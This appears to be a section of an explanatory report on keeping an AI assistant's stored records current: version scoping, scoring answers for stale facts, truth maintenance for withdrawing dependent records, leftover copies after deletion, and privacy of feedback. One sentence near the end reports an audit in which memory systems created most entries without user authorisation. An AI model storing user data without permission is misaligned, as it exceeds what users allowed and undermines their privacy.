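Hazoom and colleagues don't study how to manage outdated records, but they point out that a scope such as "portal v8.2" limits the risk. The record about password resets becomes irrelevant to people using a later version. This works only if the software can identify the customer's version. Someone who asks "Why can't my analyst reset a password?" probably won't mention it, so the search could return the old record after an upgrade. The operator can avoid this by taking the version from the customer's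 account and excluding records for other versions. The owner should also check the old rules when a new version is released, since many will still apply.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measured how often AI systems use outdated entries. They simulated conversations between ten users and an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter, with users regularly changing their preferences, plans and goals. For each question, the researchers listed the facts that an answer should contain and the outdated facts that it should leave out. They then calculated

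score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *F*))

*P* is the share of required facts that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated facts that it avoids, and λ is the share of facts on the list that are outdated. Suppose the list has four required facts and two outdated ones. An answer with three of the required facts and one outdated fact has *P* = 0.75, *F* = 0.5 and λ = 1/3. Including the outdated fact lowers its score from 0.75 to about 0.58.

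The average penalty for outdated facts across six memory systems rose from 18.2 points in the one-week test to 29.5 in the quarterly test, out of a possible 300 for three kinds of task combined. The systems' pre-penalty scores fell between the two tests, so the penalty reduced their scores by about an eighth after a week and more than a quarter after three months.

The researchers also examined 25 errors from each kind of task. Outdated entries caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. For example, one user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system still recommended a historical biography. In the other two tasks, the main problem was that the search missed some relevant facts. The entries were personal memories, and all six systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the rates may not apply to current assistants with shared records.

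The scoring method is still useful for corrections. An operator should test both that the new fact is present and that the old one is absent. The answer "The refund period is 14 days, so send the item back within 30 days" would pass a test that looks only for the new period, even though it still includes the old one.

### Withdrawing a record and whatever depends on it

Withdrawing a false record can leave other records without support. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described a solution long before language models and published a fuller account in 1979. A *truth maintenance system* stores the reasons for each belief, called *justifications*, and updates its beliefs when those reasons change. A justification has the form

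⟨*I* | *O* → *c*⟩

The system accepts the conclusion *c* if it currently accepts everything in the list *I* and nothing in the list *O*. Here are three linked records:

| Record | Accept it if | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** The refund period is 14 days | A customer's comment still counts as evidence | – |
| **B.** A gift bought three weeks ago is too old to return | The system accepts A | A holiday extension is in force |
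| **C.** Offer a voucher to a customer with a three-week-old gift | The system accepts B | – |

Suppose the shop learns that the customer was mistaken and the refund period is still 30 days:

1. The operator withdraws the comment as evidence. Record A has no other justification, so the system withdraws it.
2. Record B depends on A, so the system withdraws B.
3. Record C depends on B, so the system withdraws C.

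If a manager had separately told staff to offer vouchers for gifts of that age, C would have another justification and would remain. The "unless" column handles temporary changes. During a holiday extension, A would stay in use, but B and C would go out of use until it ended.

Doyle's method also guards against circular support. Someone might cite a help article as evidence for A when an employee had copied the article's claim from the assistant's own answer. A truth maintenance system accepts a belief only if its reasons lead back to evidence outside the circle, so when the customer's comment is withdrawn, the system withdraws A and the article's claim too.

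The main weakness is that a person or program has to record the links. If a model merges five comments into one record without listing them as sources, the system can't identify what to withdraw. A dependent record may also still be true, as sometimes happened in Fan and colleagues' tests. A practical compromise is to hide the dependent records immediately and ask their owners to review them before deleting anything.

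Storing the links is the easier part. Margalit and colleagues wrote 50 chains of four entries, each entry naming the one it came from. The service preserved every link and every writer's identity, and following a link typically took about 0.3 seconds. But the test program supplied the links, so the result doesn't show that an AI system would record them itself. The researchers followed each chain from the last entry back to its source, but an operator who withdraws a source needs to find everything that came from it.

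### Copies that survive a deletion

Deleting a record from the search index often leaves its contents elsewhere. Ding and colleagues list logs, summaries, embeddings, stored prompts and learned procedures among the places where a deleted fact can remain. If the refund record has gone through a monthly merge, the merged text could still contain the false period.

A survey of 435 works suggests that researchers have paid much less attention to removing stored information than to finding it. Of these works, 269 dealt with retrieval, 66 with forgetting and 27 with reversing the effects of bad entries. The forgetting methods usually lower an entry's priority or delete one copy. The counts depend on the survey's search and classification methods, so they don't measure how often deletion fails in commercial products. But deleting one copy may not be enough in those products either. According to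 the survey, ChatGPT's saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps all require separate deletion.

One repair method in the survey hides everything derived from the deleted source, then republishes only what still passes validation. This prevents old copies from causing errors during the repair, but it also depends on complete links. After a withdrawal, an operator should search every store for the old value and ask the assistant the original questions again.

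### Personal and confidential information

Feedback often contains more than the fact other users need. A customer might write, "Anna in your Leeds shop told me it's 14 days, and my order number is 48213." The published record needs only the refund period and its scope. Personal details can also enter through the questions that software adds to help the search, because one of them is usually the user's own question reworded. The operator should scan those questions and the stored provenance as well as the main text.

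Reviewers may need to know who submitted a correction, but identifying submitters reduces their privacy. Dhanyamraju and Raghav recommend using pseudonyms in routine records and keeping a separate list of real names that staff open only for documented security or compliance investigations. They also say that employers shouldn't use contribution counts to assess staff. That seems wise for accuracy too, since employees who feel watched may stop reporting errors.

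Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter is good evidence of where a record came from, but makes it impossible to delete personal data on request. Keeping names and original comments outside the permanent log avoids much of this problem. However, deleting a comment may remove a record's only justification. If the reviewer has checked the refund period against the current policy and stored that policy as another justification, the shop can delete the comment and keep the correction.

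Users may not realise that an assistant is storing what they write. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation. A short notice beside the feedback box could explain that comments may change the answers other people receive.

Some facts are confidential even without a name attached. For example, an employee might correct the assistant by writing that a missing feature will return in the autumn release, which the company hasn't announced. Even if each company has a separate corpus, its own assistant could still tell its customers. The person who approves a record therefore has to decide both whether it is true and who may see it. The search should apply that limit before it passes anything to the model, so that the model doesn't receive facts the user may not see.
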